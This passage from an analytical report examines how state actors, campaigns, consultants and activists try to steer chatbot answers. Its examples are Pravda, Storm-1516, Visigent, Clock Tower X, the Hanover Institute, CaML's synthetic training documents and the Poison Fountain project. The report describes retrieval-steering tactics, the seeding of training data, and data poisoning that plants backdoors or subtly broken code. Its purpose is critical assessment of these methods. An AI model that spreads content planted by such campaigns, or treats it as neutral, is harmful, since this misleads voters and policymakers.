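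None of these audits shows that Pravda has changed a model through its training. The Alliance for Securing Democracy writes that developers' training data now include the network's content, but Sadeghi and Blachez refer to data that chatbots retrieve, and a cited link also points to retrieval. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers removed the network's domains from its training data. They knew of no earlier model with a comparable filter for Russian state propaganda.

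### Citing a state outlet

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, measured how often chatbots cited Russian state media rather than how often they made false claims (Maristany de las Casas, 2025, *Talking points*). ISD gave ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek 300 prompts in five languages about the war in Ukraine. Nearly one answer in five referred to a Russian state-controlled outlet, according to The Insider's *Study finds chatbots frequently cite Russian propaganda sources*. Some of those outlets are under EU sanctions.

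This citation rate is weak evidence of whether the answers were true. ISD's *Popular chatbots are citing Russian state propaganda* notes that questions about peace talks were among the most likely to draw state sources, and a chatbot explaining Russia's negotiating position has good reason to cite them. Maristany de las Casas suggests telling users who controls a source and why it is under sanctions, instead of only removing it.

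The wording of a question also affects which sources chatbots cite. In FDD's *Surveying Foreign Influence in AI Tools* (2026), a panellist described tests in which chatbots cited Russian sources more often each time the researchers made a question more biased. ChatGPT performed worst and was the most sensitive to the bias. Grok's score understated the pro-Russian material in its answers because the researchers did not count the posts by pro-Russian influencers on X that it often showed.

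An FDD study found state-aligned propaganda in 57% of answers about global conflicts, according to AllSides' *Study warns AI chatbots amplify foreign propaganda* (2026). That figure also counts sources, so it does not mean that 57% of the answers were false.

### Whether chatbots have improved

NewsGuard also regularly tests leading chatbots on false claims spreading in the news, many of which have nothing to do with Russia. In June 2025, the subjects included the war between Israel and Iran, the shooting of two Minnesota lawmakers and a US budget bill (NewsGuard, 2025). These tests therefore measure how chatbots handle falsehoods in general, including ones that nobody planted for chatbots to pick up.

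The table uses figures from NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) and *July 2025 — AI False Claim Monitor* (2025). The debunking rates for the two Augusts are 100 percent minus the other categories.

| Month | Repeated the claim | Gave no answer | Debunked the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 18% | 31% | 51% |
| July 2025 | 20% | 5% | 75% |
| August 2025 | 35% | 0% | 65% |

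NewsGuard stressed that the rate of false answers had nearly doubled in a year. It attributed the rise to chatbots gaining web search and no longer declining questions, and Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) gives the same reasons. But the share of answers that corrected the falsehood also rose, from 51% to 65%. Whether the chatbots got worse overall depends on how much worse a false answer is than no answer.

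Most of the year's increase appeared between July and August 2025. The chatbots probably did not get that much worse in a month, and a more likely cause is that NewsGuard picks new claims each time. The results for individual products are even less reliable. In August 2025, Inflection's Pi repeated false claims 56.67% of the time, Perplexity 46.67%, and ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot 40% each, according to beSpacific's *Chatbots Spread Falsehoods 35% of the Time*. Those percentages correspond to 17, 14 and 12 answers out of 30.

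NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) reported an average of just over 28% for January 2026. That round used ten false claims to test ChatGPT-5.2, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Mistral's Le Chat, Perplexity, Pi and You.com's assistant. By then, the GPT-4o model that Alyukov and colleagues had tested the previous spring was out of date.

English-speaking users may also get better answers than others. Sadeghi, Labbe and colleagues (2025), in *AI Misinformation Monitor*, tested ten chatbots in seven languages and found failure rates above 50% in Russian and Chinese. They counted refusals to answer as failures, so the rate of false claims was lower. Still, the result fits Waight and colleagues' finding that state media have more influence in languages where a government controls much of the text.

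The most encouraging recent result comes from a test by the US broadcaster NPR, which put 30 questions written by two NewsGuard researchers to six chatbots, including Gemini and Meta AI, and to four search engines. Abu-Fadel reports that the questions drew on false narratives that Russia, China and Iran had promoted between December 2025 and July 2026. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled.

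The chatbots debunked the narrative about three-quarters of the time and failed to challenge it in 12 of 180 answers, or 7%. The search engines failed on 18 of 120 results pages, or 15%, meaning that the relevant links on the first page offered only false information. The AI summaries above the links did worse than the links. Google's summaries appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and were mostly right. Bing's appeared for fewer than half, and most failed.

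The gap between NPR's 7% and the 28% in NewsGuard's January monitor does not show that chatbots improved within months. NPR tested fewer products, and about a fifth of the answers neither debunked the narrative nor counted as failures. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the answers counted as failures still offered useful context. Both complaints apply to nearly every audit of this kind, since researchers choose questions they expect chatbots to answer badly.

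Some errors in NPR's test would have been hard for a user to spot. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it. The claim came from a video that impersonated the magazine.

### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, somebody posted a video in which a supposed former student accused James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the US Senate, of misconduct. The accusation was false, and the man in the video was probably AI-generated. The next day, Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2026) reported that the real person whose name the video used said he was not the man in it. More than 850,000 people viewed the video before X suspended the account that posted it.

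Jessica Brandt, a former head of the US intelligence community's centre on foreign influence, describes the case in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The analysis firm Graphika and other researchers linked the video to Storm-1516, a Russian group known for fake whistleblowers. The morning after it appeared, NewsGuard asked several AI products whether anyone had accused Talarico of sexual abuse. Google's Gemini and AI Overview and Microsoft's Copilot repeated the false claim. Google and Microsoft had both announced safeguards for the midterm elections the month before.

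The case closely fits the data-void explanation, because for the first hours almost nothing rebutted the accusation. AI Overview also cited pages that did not mention the accusation, so a reader who checked the links could not have found out where it came from. GDI had a related problem with Claude, which sometimes searched the web without citing sources, so GDI's researchers had to read the answers to identify them.

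Brandt argues that chatbots make such content seem authoritative by presenting it as an answer, and that they help it reach a much broader audience. The first claim is plausible, but there is no evidence yet that chatbots broaden the audience. NewsGuard tested how the chatbots would answer the question but did not measure how many voters asked it. Anyone who did ask had probably already heard the accusation, so the most likely harm is that the answer confirmed a rumour for people who were trying to check it.

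There is also no proof that Storm-1516 was aiming at chatbots. Brandt says the group may have benefited from them incidentally. The video was suited to human viewers on X and reached hundreds of thousands of them in a day. Storm-1516 had tried nearly the same accusation against Governor Tim Walz of Minnesota in the previous election cycle. According to MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), other videos circulating in October attacked two Democratic Senate candidates using the names and photographs of real people, which is also a technique for persuading human viewers. Evidence of a plan to reach chatbots might be text pages about the accusation, published alongside the video in a form that search systems could easily read.

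## Election campaigns that try to change chatbot answers

Candidates who want better answers from chatbots mostly work under their own names, unlike the group behind the Talarico video, which hid its identity. In the 2026 US midterms, a small industry of consultants and software makers offered to help such candidates.

Nearly all of this work depends on retrieval. Tim Chambers, who runs the digital arm of the public-affairs firm Dewey Square Group, told Marketplace that candidates need to appear on Wikipedia, Reddit and Common Crawl. But text that Common Crawl collects during a campaign will rarely reach a new model before the vote. *A debrief from Higher Ground’s California Primary AI Debrief, June 24, 2026* (2026), by Higher Ground Labs, an investor in left-leaning campaign technology, reports what consultants saw in California's June primary. Chatbots that searched the web picked up breaking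 news within hours. Some answers that relied on training data discussed a candidate's 2020 run for president and missed that he was now running for governor.

### Dustin Lloyd's new web page

Dustin Lloyd, an Army veteran, was running for Missouri's 39th House district. At first, chatbots gave only basic information about him and left out his interest in helping small businesses. One chatbot's answer favored his primary opponent, Tanya Lakins, because of that issue.

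Lloyd then got a report from CampSight, a tool that shows candidates what chatbots tell voters about them. It rated his website and his presence on Wikipedia and Ballotpedia as weak, and suggested posting threads on Reddit. NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, reports that CampSight also proposed clearer wording for his policy pages, keywords to stand out in chatbot searches, and extra code to help chatbots pick up the site. Lloyd published his question-and-answer page and made other edits. Chatbots began to connect his personal history with his policy goals, and the one that had recommended Lakins now recommended Lloyd instead.

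The new description probably did come from his page, because there are few other sources on a first-time candidate's life. The new recommendation is much weaker evidence that the page had an effect. If a chatbot picks each of two candidates half the time, and someone asks it once before an edit and once after, it will switch from Lakins to Lloyd in a quarter of tests even if the edit does nothing.

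Chatbot answers to some questions about candidates vary even when the question is the same. EconoTimes' *Visigent Proposal Targets AI Chatbot Answers in Massachusetts Race* (2026) reports that the Center for Campaign Innovation, which studies campaign methods, examined 3,816 chatbot answers about 161 candidates for Congress. When the researchers repeated a question to the same chatbot, the answer was equally favourable to the candidate only 66% of the time. In WTOP's *How AI is starting to influence political campaigns* (2026), Jordan Haines, whose team built CampSight, also describes "volatility and noise" in the answers. Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports on an MIT project which found that answers can also differ between users, though its researchers consider it too early for firm conclusions about bias.

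Lloyd told The Straits Times that he was working on his online presence every day, so even a real effect could not be credited to one page. A proper test would involve asking chatbots the same question dozens of times before and after the edits, and doing the same for similar candidates who changed nothing. Run for Something, the progressive group behind CampSight, is in a good position to run one because CampSight queries chatbots daily and the group planned to endorse close to 400 candidates.

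The Center for Campaign Innovation's study also gives a reason to doubt that a better website is enough. Campaign websites appeared in 55% of the answers, but answers that cited a candidate's own site were no more favourable to that candidate than the rest. This is a correlation, and it could hide a benefit if chatbots cite campaign sites mostly when a candidate has had little press coverage. A site can also supply a campaign's preferred wording without making the answer more favourable, and a change of wording is the better-supported part of Lloyd's result.

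New Jersey's 2025 election for governor provides similar evidence. GPS Impact, a consultancy whose chief innovation officer is a longtime Democratic researcher, scored campaign websites on how well they should perform in AI search. The Republican Jack Ciattarelli's site got 74 and the Democrat Mikie Sherrill's got 66. Yet when the firm asked Google's AI what Ciattarelli would do about healthcare, it cited none of his pages, according to Campaigns & Elections' *The ‘Do My Own Research’ Voter Has a New Research Assistant*. Its sources included a union federation and Planned Parenthood, both of which had endorsed Sherrill. About half the citations in answers about Sherrill led to pages she controlled, many of them on YouTube or her official congressional website, which a challenger like Lloyd can't have. The firm blames technical faults that its score evidently missed.

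### The proposal for Mike Minogue

If chatbots take most of their material from other people's websites, a campaign has an incentive to get onto those sites. In a presentation that Reuters obtained, Visigent, a firm in Austin, Texas, proposed to do this for Mike Minogue, the Republican candidate for governor of Massachusetts.

Under the plan, Visigent would create hundreds of policy pages that chatbots could read easily, buy placements on reputable sites that chatbots already cite, and produce material for YouTube and Reddit. It would also track how ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok answered political questions, and keep altering the content until the answers reflected Minogue's platform. The presentation describes the aim as becoming "the recommendation inside the AI answer", according to The Jerusalem Post.

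Visigent's chief executive, Thomas Howell, told Reuters that political consulting starts at $5,000 a month and can reach $50,000 with paid media, placements or work with influencers. The presentation also listed a possible $200,000 success fee for a "category win". Six months at the top rate plus the success fee would cost $500,000.

Nobody has established that Minogue's campaign adopted any of this. The campaign did not answer Reuters' requests for comment, and Howell said six political campaigns were clients but would not name them. The document is good evidence of what consultants were selling in 2026, but it provides no evidence about what chatbots told voters in Massachusetts.

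The paid placements are the part of the plan most likely to work. In the Center for Campaign Innovation's study, regional newspapers and broadcasters supplied about 30% of all citations, twice the share of campaign websites. Evertune, a company that sells marketing for AI search, found that about 86% of ChatGPT's sources on midterm questions were "earned" sites, mainly news outlets, compared with 41% across all the questions it ran in July. Evertune suspects that developers steered their models towards trusted sources for elections. That would limit what a campaign can achieve with its own pages and make a place on a news site more valuable. The paid placements are also where readers most need a label showing who paid.

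The editing loop is less convincing because answers vary from one attempt to the next. A team that edits until it sees the answer it wants will eventually see it by chance and credit the last edit. Visigent's measure of success, "AI recommendation share", is how often chatbots include a candidate in their answers. Unless the client fixes the list of questions in advance, a consultant can raise that share by choosing questions that suit the candidate.

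### Democratic tools and Republican ones

CampSight is the best-documented product of this kind. The Run for Something Action Fund, which recruits young progressive candidates, launched it in June 2026 after almost a year of work. Its *CampSight* page invites campaigns to "Control your campaign's AI narrative". The software questions chatbots in ordinary browser sessions because answers obtained through APIs can differ from what voters see. It simulates different kinds of voter, such as a single mother concerned about childcare or a retiree worried about Social Security, and then advises the campaign on what to publish or rewrite. More than 60 campaigns and organisations joined the waiting list.

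Some of the problems were simple omissions. Amanda Litman, a co-founder of Run for Something, told NOTUS that for a while chatbots didn't list the Democrat when someone asked who was running for the Senate in Mississippi. She blamed a lack of well-structured information, not censorship. In the Denver area, chatbots did not recognise the regional transit board as an elected office. A candidate for the board fixed this by getting Ballotpedia profiles for himself and his opponents, so that the site would list the race. This gave voters a fuller answer, though he gave up any advantage from being the only candidate a chatbot could find.

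Caucus AI, which found that Wikipedia edits can reach a chatbot in minutes, also has Democratic ties. Its co-founder Meg Schwenzfeier was chief analytics officer of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign. The company tracks what chatbots tell people about every candidate for the Senate, the House and governor. Three chatbots repeated the slogan of Mary Peltola, the Democratic challenger for the Senate in Alaska: "Fish. Family. Freedom." Schwenzfeier told The Straits Times that the company was still trying to find out why they repeated that slogan.

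In a third project, Orchestra, a Democratic-aligned public-relations firm, paid Evertune to study how chatbots describe candidates and parties. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that in Georgia's Senate race, chatbots cited the Democrat Jon Ossoff's detailed, clearly labelled issue pages more than those of the Republican Mike Collins. On the economy, however, they presented the Republican argument for more energy and cheaper government as a coherent story, and the Democratic arguments as fragments. Evertune attributes this difference to how consistently each party repeats its case across campaign material, official records and the press. If so, a party can influence chatbots by repeating its message consistently, without any GEO.

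The same study found that chatbots would not endorse a candidate, but Haines called them "surprisingly willing" to recommend one. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) also reported chatbots recommending candidates on the eve of the election. The wording of the question may explain the conflict. In CampSight's sample question, the user claims to be liberal and to care about affordability, which gives the chatbot a basis for choosing a candidate. If so, a campaign that wants recommendations would have to prepare for questions from many kinds of voter instead of one general question.

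The public record probably understates Republican efforts to change chatbot answers. Litman said that as far as she knew, nobody on the right was doing anything similar. NOTUS looked at AI tools from right-leaning organisations and found no equivalent to CampSight, and the Republican Party's national and House campaign committees did not respond to its questions. But Visigent's proposal shows that consultants were pitching the same service to Republicans by the autumn, and a private contract leaves less trace than a product with a public launch. Survey data presented at the Higher Ground event also put Republicans about 20 percentage points ahead of the left in adopting AI for campaigns generally, so they are unlikely to have overlooked chatbots.

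### Which sites let chatbots in

All of these efforts rely on a chatbot being able to open the page. According to Dewey Square's research, published in February 2026, chatbots can open pages more easily on far-right and unreliable sites than on centre-left and highly factual ones.

Publishers' business decisions account for at least some of the gap. The New York Times uses software to keep AI companies from copying its pages. Run for Something found that chatbots often left out publications with paywalls and news companies that had sued AI developers. A site that is funded by donations or wants to spread a message has less to lose by letting crawlers in.

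Dewey Square helps clients make their websites accessible to chatbots, so the finding supports a service it sells. Its research also measured access rather than use, and a chatbot can open a page without citing it. The available citation counts don't suggest that unreliable sites dominate. In California, chatbots relied heavily on local nonprofit newsrooms. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) put 2,400 questions about voting in ten states to six models. The models mostly cited government sources for ordinary questions and news media for questions built on misleading claims, and no model affirmed those claims more than 4% of the time. However, the researchers grouped sources by type, not by political leaning or reliability, so the news sources could have included partisan sites that chatbots can easily read.

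Consultants disagree about which social media sites chatbots cite most. Visigent's presentation emphasised Reddit, and Litman said that chatbots cited Reddit and LinkedIn far more than Facebook and Instagram. The Higher Ground debrief listed Facebook among the most-cited sites. Both accounts could be true of different chatbots. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, only Meta's Muse Spark tended to cite social media, especially Facebook and Instagram, which Meta owns. A campaign that pays for Reddit posts may therefore reach users of some chatbots but not others.

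Campaigns have neglected official pages, which are a cheaper way to influence chatbot answers. Chatbots constantly cited the California Secretary of State's page of candidate statements, but only one of the four candidates for governor the consultants tracked had submitted one.

### How far one small website can reach

The Ballot Brief, which does not belong to any campaign, reached more chatbot answers than any campaign website is known to have reached. Ben Torres Ezrick, who has held senior jobs at Google, Zoom and the video platform Rumble, built it because he found looking up candidates frustrating. AI agents search the web and compile its candidate profiles.

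Duncan and Schaul measured how often chatbots cited the Ballot Brief for The Washington Post, working with the data firm Promptwatch. For an address in each of the country's roughly 3,100 counties, they asked chatbots from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Perplexity for a voter guide listing every race and the candidates' positions on the biggest issues. ChatGPT cited the site in 22% of its answers, more than any other source in September, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Ezrick's own data showed more than 680,000 references to the site by Microsoft's AI systems in 30 days.

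The question suited the site because it asked for every race and every candidate's positions, which is what Ezrick's pages provide, and few other sites cover the whole country in that format. The citation rates would probably be lower for a question about one senator's record on taxes. But a voter filling in a ballot could easily ask for a guide, so the test reflects a realistic use.

The profiles were often wrong. Besides the mistakes about Senator Husted and the two Robert Garcias, the site listed the wrong committee posts for several House members. Some profiles lacked voting records or wrongly stated that a member of Congress seemed to have no campaign website. Ezrick changed several things about how the site works after the reporters showed him their findings.

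The reporters documented mistakes on the Ballot Brief, not favouritism. A founder of the site used to work for Rumble, which provides technology for Donald Trump's Truth Social, but that is not evidence that the site is partisan. However, someone who wanted to help one party could build the same kind of site and write longer, warmer profiles for that party's candidates while keeping every profile accurate.

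Chatbots also regularly cited two other new sites that depend on AI, DecodeTheVote and Smarter.Vote. The founder of Smarter.Vote counted 1.7 million citations by AI bots, far more than the number of human visitors, and thinks chatbots cite it more because it lists its sources. In separate research at Northwestern University, Mowafak Allaham found that AI had produced 16% of the sources that chatbots cited on politics, health and the environment.

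After the reporters shared their results with OpenAI, the share of ChatGPT answers citing the Ballot Brief fell to 4%. OpenAI said that it acts when people bring problems to its attention, and its intervention is the most likely cause. Ballotpedia also lifted its accidental block on ChatGPT at about the same time, so ChatGPT may have cited that long-established reference, which has a staff of about 90, in place of the one-man Ballot Brief. Either way, decisions by other companies removed most of the Ballot Brief's presence in ChatGPT within weeks. Anthropic did not explain why Claude had meanwhile begun to link to the site often.

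In *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides*, Schaul and Duncan (2026) traced some wrong answers to other small sites. ChatGPT placed Burke County, Georgia, in the wrong congressional district because myvotega.com had made the same mistake. The site's owner, who described himself as "just a guy with a laptop", corrected the page. Across all the guides, chatbots named no congressional district 48% of the time and the wrong one in 22% of the remaining cases, so only about 41% of the guides gave the right district. If a chatbot lists candidates for the wrong district, a campaign's effort to improve its own description doesn't reach that voter.

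### Scotland, and the weeks after the vote

Almost all public reporting on campaigns that try to steer chatbots comes from the United States. The closest foreign evidence comes from Scotland, where the British think-tank Demos tested chatbots before the parliamentary election of May 2026. More than a third of the answers were inaccurate. Chatbots invented candidates, accusations of nepotism and financial scandals, and sometimes wrongly stated that an incumbent was running.

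Demos found errors rather than steering, but its results make steering harder to identify elsewhere. If a chatbot can generate a false scandal on its own, a smear in an answer doesn't prove that an opponent planted it. Investigators would have to find the page the smear came from, as Schaul and Duncan did in Georgia.

Campaigns may find it easier to influence chatbot answers in languages with less election coverage. De la Fuente and colleagues judged 71% of English answers accurate and complete, compared with 55% of Spanish ones. Haines found that chatbots used different sources when he translated the same question. Nobody has tested whether a candidate's page affects answers more in languages with less coverage.

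A month after the November 3 US election, there seems to be no public assessment of whether any of this work changed a result. The closest is a Run for Something case study of California's June primary for governor, in which the billionaire Tom Steyer spent more than $200 million of his own money and finished third. Chatbots had ranked him sixth on working-class affordability, the cost of living and education funding, often citing Reddit threads alongside established newsrooms. The case study, which the group shared with NOTUS, describes these unflattering answers as a factor in his defeat.

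The rankings don't support that conclusion. The same news coverage, and the same doubts about a billionaire who promised to make life affordable, could have influenced both voters and the chatbots' answers. Steyer also did better with voters than with the chatbots, finishing third overall after they had ranked him sixth on several issues. Run for Something has a commercial interest in the claim that chatbots made a rich candidate lose, because it helps sell the group's product.

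The group could have gathered better evidence of whether the advice works by giving CampSight to a random half of the campaigns on its waiting list and comparing the chatbots' answers about the two halves. Even 60 campaigns would probably be too few to detect an effect on votes.

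## Activists, interest groups and lobbying

Governments and campaign groups also try to change what chatbots say about wars, laws and causes. They can wait longer for results than a candidate can, because a page that doesn't affect chatbots' answers this month may still be used to train a model next year. Israel's efforts are the best documented, since US law requires firms that do political work for a foreign government to file their contracts and copies of what they publish.

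### The Clock Tower X contract

Clock Tower X is a digital agency run by Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. On September 18, 2025, it registered to work for Israel through the advertising group Havas. Sludge's *Israel’s New U.S. Influence Campaigns Target TikTok, Churches, and ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the agreement was worth $6 million and ran to the end of the year. Most of the promised work was conventional. At least 80% of the content had to suit young audiences on platforms such as TikTok and YouTube, and it had to reach 50 million impressions a month. But the firm also agreed to supply "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations", according to the filing, as quoted by the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft.

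Clock Tower X then built a network of nine to eleven websites, depending on the report, each with its own name and subject. Allyvia, for example, promotes the military alliance between the two countries, and Fact Signal presents itself as a fact-checker. Market Brew, a company that Parscale's firm invests in, built an imitation chatbot to test which pages it would pick up, and well-sourced, factual and tightly organised text did best, according to Axios' *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (2026). Most of the sites average only a few hundred visitors a month, Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026) reports.

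Drop Site News also describes a $46.5 million contract to influence chatbots, a figure that probably far overstates the spending on chatbots. The total seems to combine three agreements: the $6 million for 2025, a later $9 million, and $31.5 million for April to October 2026. In its filing for that last period, Clock Tower X (2026) listed seven monthly payments of $4.5 million, all for "Digital Advertising". It described the purpose as a national campaign against antisemitism and did not mention chatbots. Nobody outside the firm knows how much it spent on the websites.

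Parscale's team told Axios that popular AI systems were using information from the sites, but declined to provide data. Reporters who checked got different results. Axios asked ChatGPT a question using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. Washington Examiner's *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT* describes a similar result with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. But when Drop Site News asked Perplexity whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, the chatbot answered "yes" and listed Allyvia as its main source. Correio do Brasil's *Israel investe milhões para influenciar respostas de IA sobre Gaza* (2026) reports that Microsoft's Copilot cited the network too. Copilot also produced nearly all the Pravda citations in the audit by Alyukov and colleagues, so the choice of chatbot may explain much of the difference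 in results.

Drop Site News concludes that the campaign is working, and disinformation experts who reviewed its analysis support that conclusion. The evidence supports only the narrower claim that some chatbots retrieve the pages. Perplexity might have said "yes" without Allyvia, since many American officials and think tanks make the same case. Testing this would require asking the question many times with the site available and many times with it blocked.

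The network has also appeared in Common Crawl since early 2026. Correio do Brasil treats this as successful infiltration of training data because the archive supplied most of the training text for GPT-3. But GPT-3 dates from 2020, and pages in the archive still have to pass each developer's filters. The network's pages are tidier than the comment sections that Graf and colleagues studied, so they would probably pass more often. It is unknown whether any current model has learned from them.

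### A think tank without named researchers

In August 2026, a website calling itself the Hanover Institute for Public Policy published 124 research papers totaling more than 560,000 words in nine days. Piro, a New York media company, ran the site for Israel's government advertising agency, again through Havas, according to +972 Magazine's *Israel’s flailing chatbot army* (2026).

Nearly every headline was a question that a user might type into a chatbot, such as whether Israel has a policy of starvation in Gaza. This makes sense because search systems favour text that resembles the question. The site also had a file that helps language models read its pages, and Piro sells a service called AI Story Optimization. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* reports that a detection tool classified three articles as entirely AI-written, apart from their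 bibliographies. Such tools make mistakes, but Hanover's operators produced 73 papers on August 12 and 13, more than most human teams could write in two days.

At first the operators claimed on the site to have no outside funding, according to +972 Magazine, but the version that 404 Media describes had Piro's name at the foot of every page. The operators explained there that the researchers were anonymous because the subject attracts harassment and because readers should judge the sources. Piro also filed the articles with the Department of Justice, along with invoices for $1 million that covered audience research, scripts and distribution as well as writing.

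404 Media reported on how the papers were made and who paid for them, but did not test whether chatbots cited the papers or answered differently because of them.

### Wikipedia as a way in

Models train on Wikipedia and chatbots search it, so a single edit can reach a chatbot's answer by either route. Evidence of tampering with articles is fairly common, but it much less often shows that the tampering was meant to influence chatbots.

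The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that a London communications firm paid an editor to alter Wikipedia articles for high-profile clients. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), researcher Alberto Fittarelli says that such operators want to shape the perceptions of large populations, and that small edits work because hardly anyone notices them. He was talking about human readers, but a chatbot that repeats an altered article would extend the effect to its users.

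Links to the Pravda network have also appeared as sources in Wikipedia articles, chatbot answers and the notes that X users add to posts. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) dates the growth in links on Wikipedia and X from February 24, 2022, when Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. ChatGPT was released nine months later, so chatbots can't have been the original reason for the growth. Some of the links may also come from editors who mistook the sites for ordinary news.

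Public-relations firms are more explicit about chatbots. The agency founder Ronn Torossian calls Wikipedia "the most important infrastructure asset in modern PR" and promises that brands that handle it well will become more visible in AI. He tells clients to win enough press coverage to deserve an article, then to report errors on its discussion page, where other editors can see who is asking. These claims are marketing and don't show that the method works. The most important difference from the London firm's approach is that the client doesn't hide its involvement.

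### Training text that favours animals

Some activists want to change a model's general values rather than its answer to a particular question. Compassion in Machine Learning (CaML), a small nonprofit, writes training text meant to make models care about animals. CaML (2026) argues that models learn from far more text about human welfare than about animal welfare, and that powerful AI systems could make the resulting neglect of animals permanent.

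The method is to add invented policy memos, research abstracts and institutional reports to a model's training data. In them, people who take animals into account make good decisions, but the documents contain no instruction to care about animals. According to *Teaching AI Compassion Through Synthetic Documents*, the model learns to associate compassion with competence, and this instils values more robustly than training on example answers.

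CaML asks AI developers to include the material in their training data. Developers told the group that they were busy and needed something easy to add. CaML planned to generate 1.2 million documents with one of Google's Gemini models, on a computing budget of about $10,000 a year. That is nearly 5,000 times as many documents as the gibberish backdoor needed. No activist could get that many into a training set through comment boxes, but a willing developer could add them directly. The group's experiments are therefore some evidence of what such a developer could do, but very little evidence of what outsiders can achieve alone.

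Other advocates write for the open web and hope that crawlers collect their text. *Assert, Don't Describe* advises them on style, based on tests of how the wording of fine-tuning data changes a model's views on animal welfare. It recommends stating a position in moral terms and avoiding both hedging and very concrete descriptions of what animals go through. The guide lists Wikipedia among the places where advocates write, but Wikipedia's rules require a neutral tone, so its editors would probably remove text that followed this advice.

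### Damaging models

The people behind Poison Fountain, a project launched in January 2026, want to make AI models perform worse. They ask website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data, including code with subtle logic errors, according to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*. A source told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, according to Futurism's summary of the report. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) describes part of the aim as drawing attention to how vulnerable AI systems are.

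This sabotage is data poisoning in the strict sense, but it has almost nothing in common with persuasion. Someone who wants a chatbot to favour a party or a law needs users to keep trusting it, so the model should be wrong or one-sided on that subject and perform as well as before on everything else. A saboteur wants the code to stop working so that users complain or leave, which harms the developer.

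Developers can also notice sabotage more easily than slant. They constantly test whether their models write working code, and they can run a suspicious program before training on it. They have no comparable test for whether an answer about Gaza or animal farming leans too far one way, because people disagree about what a balanced answer is. Because Poison Fountain has been publicized, developers can also look for its links and block them.

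SC Media notes that the project drew on research in which a small amount of malicious data did significant harm. If this means results like Souly and colleagues' finding that 250 documents can create a backdoor, it is weak support for the project, because a backdoor leaves a model's ordinary output intact. Halder and colleagues measured general damage, but they corrupted a share of the whole training text, and it would take an enormous amount of bad code to make up a noticeable share of a web-scale dataset. According to Futurism, the threat could work in theory at a large enough scale.

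### From a planted page to a policy decision

Lobbyists could use all the techniques for persuading chatbots, and some of the sponsored pages already address policy questions, such as whether to expand military cooperation with Israel. Congress and the president make that decision, and a chatbot's answer could affect it in two ways. An official, or an assistant drafting a briefing, might ask the chatbot directly. Or many voters might ask it, change their minds and put pressure on their representatives. The US definition of political activity that Clock Tower X had to apply in its filing covers both, since it includes attempts to influence officials or "any section of the public" on policy.

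Either way, several things have to happen in turn.

| Step | Evidence from the Israeli campaigns |
|---|---|
| A sponsor publishes pages meant for chatbots | Strong: contracts, filings and the sites themselves |
| A chatbot retrieves them | Moderate: Perplexity and Copilot cited some, while tests of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude found no citations |
| The answer changes as a result | Weak: no comparison with the pages blocked |
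| An official or a voter relies on the answer | Not tested: reporters asked the questions |
| A policy changes | Not tested |

There is no sign so far that the campaign has improved American opinion of Israel. Axios cites a Pew survey in which 60% of Americans had an unfavourable view of Israel, up from 53% a year earlier. Opinion might have fallen further without the campaign, but the government that paid for it has little evidence that it produced the "sentiment movement" by which the contract measures performance.

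In 2024 Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying a firm called STOIC $2 million to influence Democratic members of Congress, according to a New York Times report described by Michigan Public (2024). The campaign used websites that hid their common origin, and technology companies that investigated it found little sign that it caught on.

Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the watchdog group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that he had never before heard of any lobbying interest, foreign or domestic, manipulating search results. That is some evidence that the practice is rare, but consultants already sell this service to brands and candidates. A trade association could buy it to influence debate on a bill without telling anyone, whereas Israel has to file disclosures.

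Gaza is also one of the hardest subjects to influence, because chatbots can draw on thousands of established sources about it. A clause in a bill on chemical labelling is closer to a data void, because the affected industry may have written most of what exists about it. A legislative aide who asks a chatbot what the clause would cost could get the industry's figure even if nobody had planted it. I expect the first measurable effect on policy to come from an obscure provision like this. To test for such an effect, researchers could have policy staff write the same briefing with a chatbot, let the chatbot read the sponsored pages for a random half of them, and compare the recommendations.

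### Is it just advocacy?

Interest groups have long courted the people who write encyclopedias, textbooks and newspaper articles. Scott Stouffer, Market Brew's founder, defends his work in those terms, telling Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly and that the point is "making sure your facts are eligible to be part of it". Parscale told the Washington Examiner that his filings were public and that he was correcting false claims. Common Crawl itself invites people to take part. Its *Introducing the AI Visibility Audit* (2026) offers GEO professionals a free guide to staying in "the crawl that trains them".

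Supporters of Israel can add that the other side has powerful sources too. Al Jazeera, which Qatar controls, is one of the two sources that leading chatbots use most on the conflict, according to an analysis by the conservative Washington Free Beacon. Part of that analysis relies on the chatbots' answers to reporters about which sources they use. Those answers are poor evidence, since a chatbot has no record of the sources it has cited to other users. Al Jazeera also has a large human audience, so frequent citation doesn't mean that anyone wrote its articles for machines.

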